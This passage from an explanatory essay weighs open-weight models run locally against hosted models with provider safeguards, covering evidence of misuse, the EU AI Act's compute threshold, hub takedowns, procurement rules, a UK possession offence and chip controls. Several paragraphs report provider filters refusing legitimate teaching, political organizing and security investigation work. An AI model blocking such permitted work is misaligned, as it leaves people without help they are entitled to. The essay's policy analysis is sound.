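Its phrase about models covers several arrangements. Illegal resellers sell access to hosted models, so those attacks did involve a provider, whose account checks failed. An open model could have been running on the attacker's own computer, on a rented server or on a commercial service that hosts open models for customers. Martin reports no figures for any of these. A hundred agents with long conversations need several times the memory of the best laptop, so attacks on many targets at once probably use rented machines or hosted services. One patient attacker with a smaller model could work from home. If that is right, companies that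 rent out servers could address a good part of the problem.

Evidence on propaganda has a similar gap. Sokhansanj describes a Russian-backed outlet that raised its daily output of articles 2.4 times with the hosted model GPT-3. A report on the 2024 elections found uses of generative AI in 80% of the countries that voted, but in most cases nobody could identify the model. Researchers have also tested older models that run locally, including Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, and found that over half of the election disinformation the models wrote was indistinguishable from human writing. These tests show that local models can produce propaganda, but not whether propagandists use them. Sokhansanj acknowledges that the evidence on local AI is limited, and in July 2025 knew of no real case in which someone had used generative AI to make a harmful biological or chemical material.

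The clearest harm from running models on private machines is probably child abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and then generate pictures offline, with no opportunity for detection.

Providers of hosted models can find and publish records of misuse, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2024, but when someone misuses a model on a laptop, the only records are on that laptop. A shortage of documented local cases is therefore weak evidence that local misuse is rare. Police and security firms could improve the evidence by recording which model was on each seized computer or server used in an attack that they examine, and who owned the machine.

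### The case for models without a provider

The opposing case starts with the power these safeguards give providers. A company that reads requests to catch criminals can read everyone else's too, and it decides what counts as misuse. The Chinese chatbots hide the name of China's leader with the same kind of filter that ChatGPT uses. The Meta AI result suggests that an American company may also treat questions about itself differently, without any government asking it to.

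Sokhansanj raises concerns about oversight of local models but also gives reasons to use them. Providers' filters are often too broad and block legitimate teaching and political organizing. Lawyers who paste a client's papers into a hosted service risk losing the legal protection for those papers. A model that runs locally lets an activist draft a leaflet without leaving a copy with a company that a government can pressure.

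Refusals can also hinder people who defend computers. An investigator who uses a model to study a break-in has to show it the attacker's commands and malicious code, and a filter may misclassify this as a request for help with an attack. Hugging Face has used an open-weight model to investigate an intrusion. No provider can refuse an investigator who works this way or close the account partway through. If the model runs on the investigator's own machine, any passwords in the logs don't have to go to another company.

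A provider could verify security teams and relax its filters for them, which would serve large companies well, but it would still decide who qualifies. A small clinic that discovers an attack at night may not have applied in advance. A stronger objection to open-weight models is that attackers can also run them without a provider's filters. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. That is a reason to be careful about releasing stronger models, but a poor one for keeping defenders away from models that attackers have already downloaded.

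Open models trail the best hosted models by about four months, so a provider that refuses a dangerous request delays a determined person by roughly that long, if the weights of an equally capable model then come out. The delay is worthless for fake invoices, because older models write them well enough. But if the person wants help with a weapon that could kill thousands, four months might allow time to prepare a defence. Nobody can restore the delay once a developer has published weights with that ability, so the decision to release them matters more than any later control.

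### What the law can reach

The EU's AI Act (2024) exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as supplying technical documentation, if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models have to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

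A common estimate for the calculations in training is

6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, this gives 5.4 × 10²⁴, about half the threshold. With 100 billion parameters, it gives 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it. So most models that fit on a gaming card probably escape the strictest duties. The threshold can also understate what a small model can do, because developers can train it on a larger model's answers, and it may do better still if it reasons for longer before answering. Ansari points out that the threshold doesn't count the computing power used to run a model.

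The act can therefore require a large developer to test a model before releasing it in Europe, but it can't recall the model file after release. It also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

Hubs are easy to find and have staff who can respond to an order. Hugging Face once quickly took down a model trained on posts from a hateful section of 4chan, but the model stayed available elsewhere. Removal keeps a file away from casual visitors but not from someone who is looking for it. A hub can also check for tampered models, which malicious users sometimes upload in place of legitimate ones. These checks protect people who download models in good faith, whom rules on misuse would not help.

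Governments can also put pressure on buyers. In a November 20, 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule is simple to enforce because the government can ask its suppliers which models they run and stop paying those that break it. The rule doesn't apply to individuals or companies without such contracts.

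Whether the rule makes sense depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A Chinese model on an American company's server doesn't send prompts to China by itself, and it lacks the filters that Ablove and colleagues found. The remaining concern is what the model learned in training, such as the official statements that *R1dacted* describes or a hidden fault. Buyers can test for official statements more easily than for hidden faults. A ban would also have to define a Chinese model, which is hard when an American company has retrained the model.

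The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because it covers possession, the offence applies to tools on private machines, which most of the other measures don't reach. Police who seize a laptop could charge its owner over the tool even if they found no images. But they still need a tip-off, an undercover operation or another reason to search a particular person's laptop.

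A ban on possession suits these tools because they have almost no lawful use. It would be a poor fit for a general language model, because the same file can help someone repair a program or attack one, and banning it would turn millions of ordinary users into offenders.

Chip controls are the furthest removed from the user. Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of its most powerful AI chips to China. This makes it harder to train new large models, although Chinese companies have still released competitive ones, and it doesn't affect the laptops and gaming cards people already own. Misuse would also be hard to detect from a chip's operations, because summarizing a letter and writing malware involve the same kinds of calculation. Limits on how many chips one buyer can acquire could restrict training and attacks that use hundreds of AI agents, but they wouldn't affect a person with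 one laptop.

### The six powers at home and on a rented server

A person who runs an open-weight model at home has the same powers as the laptop owner who used llama.cpp. On a rented server, she can still choose and retrain the model, and its developer still can't change or stop her copy.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, the server's owner can usually read what the model processes, check who the customer is and switch the machine off. The owner didn't choose the model, but it can do much of what a model provider does if a law or its own contract requires it to.

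Governments have the most influence over the terms on which hardware and software will run a model. They set rules for developers before a release and for companies that sell chips or rent out servers. Those rules can change which models a user will be able to run next year, but they don't change a file already on the user's disk.
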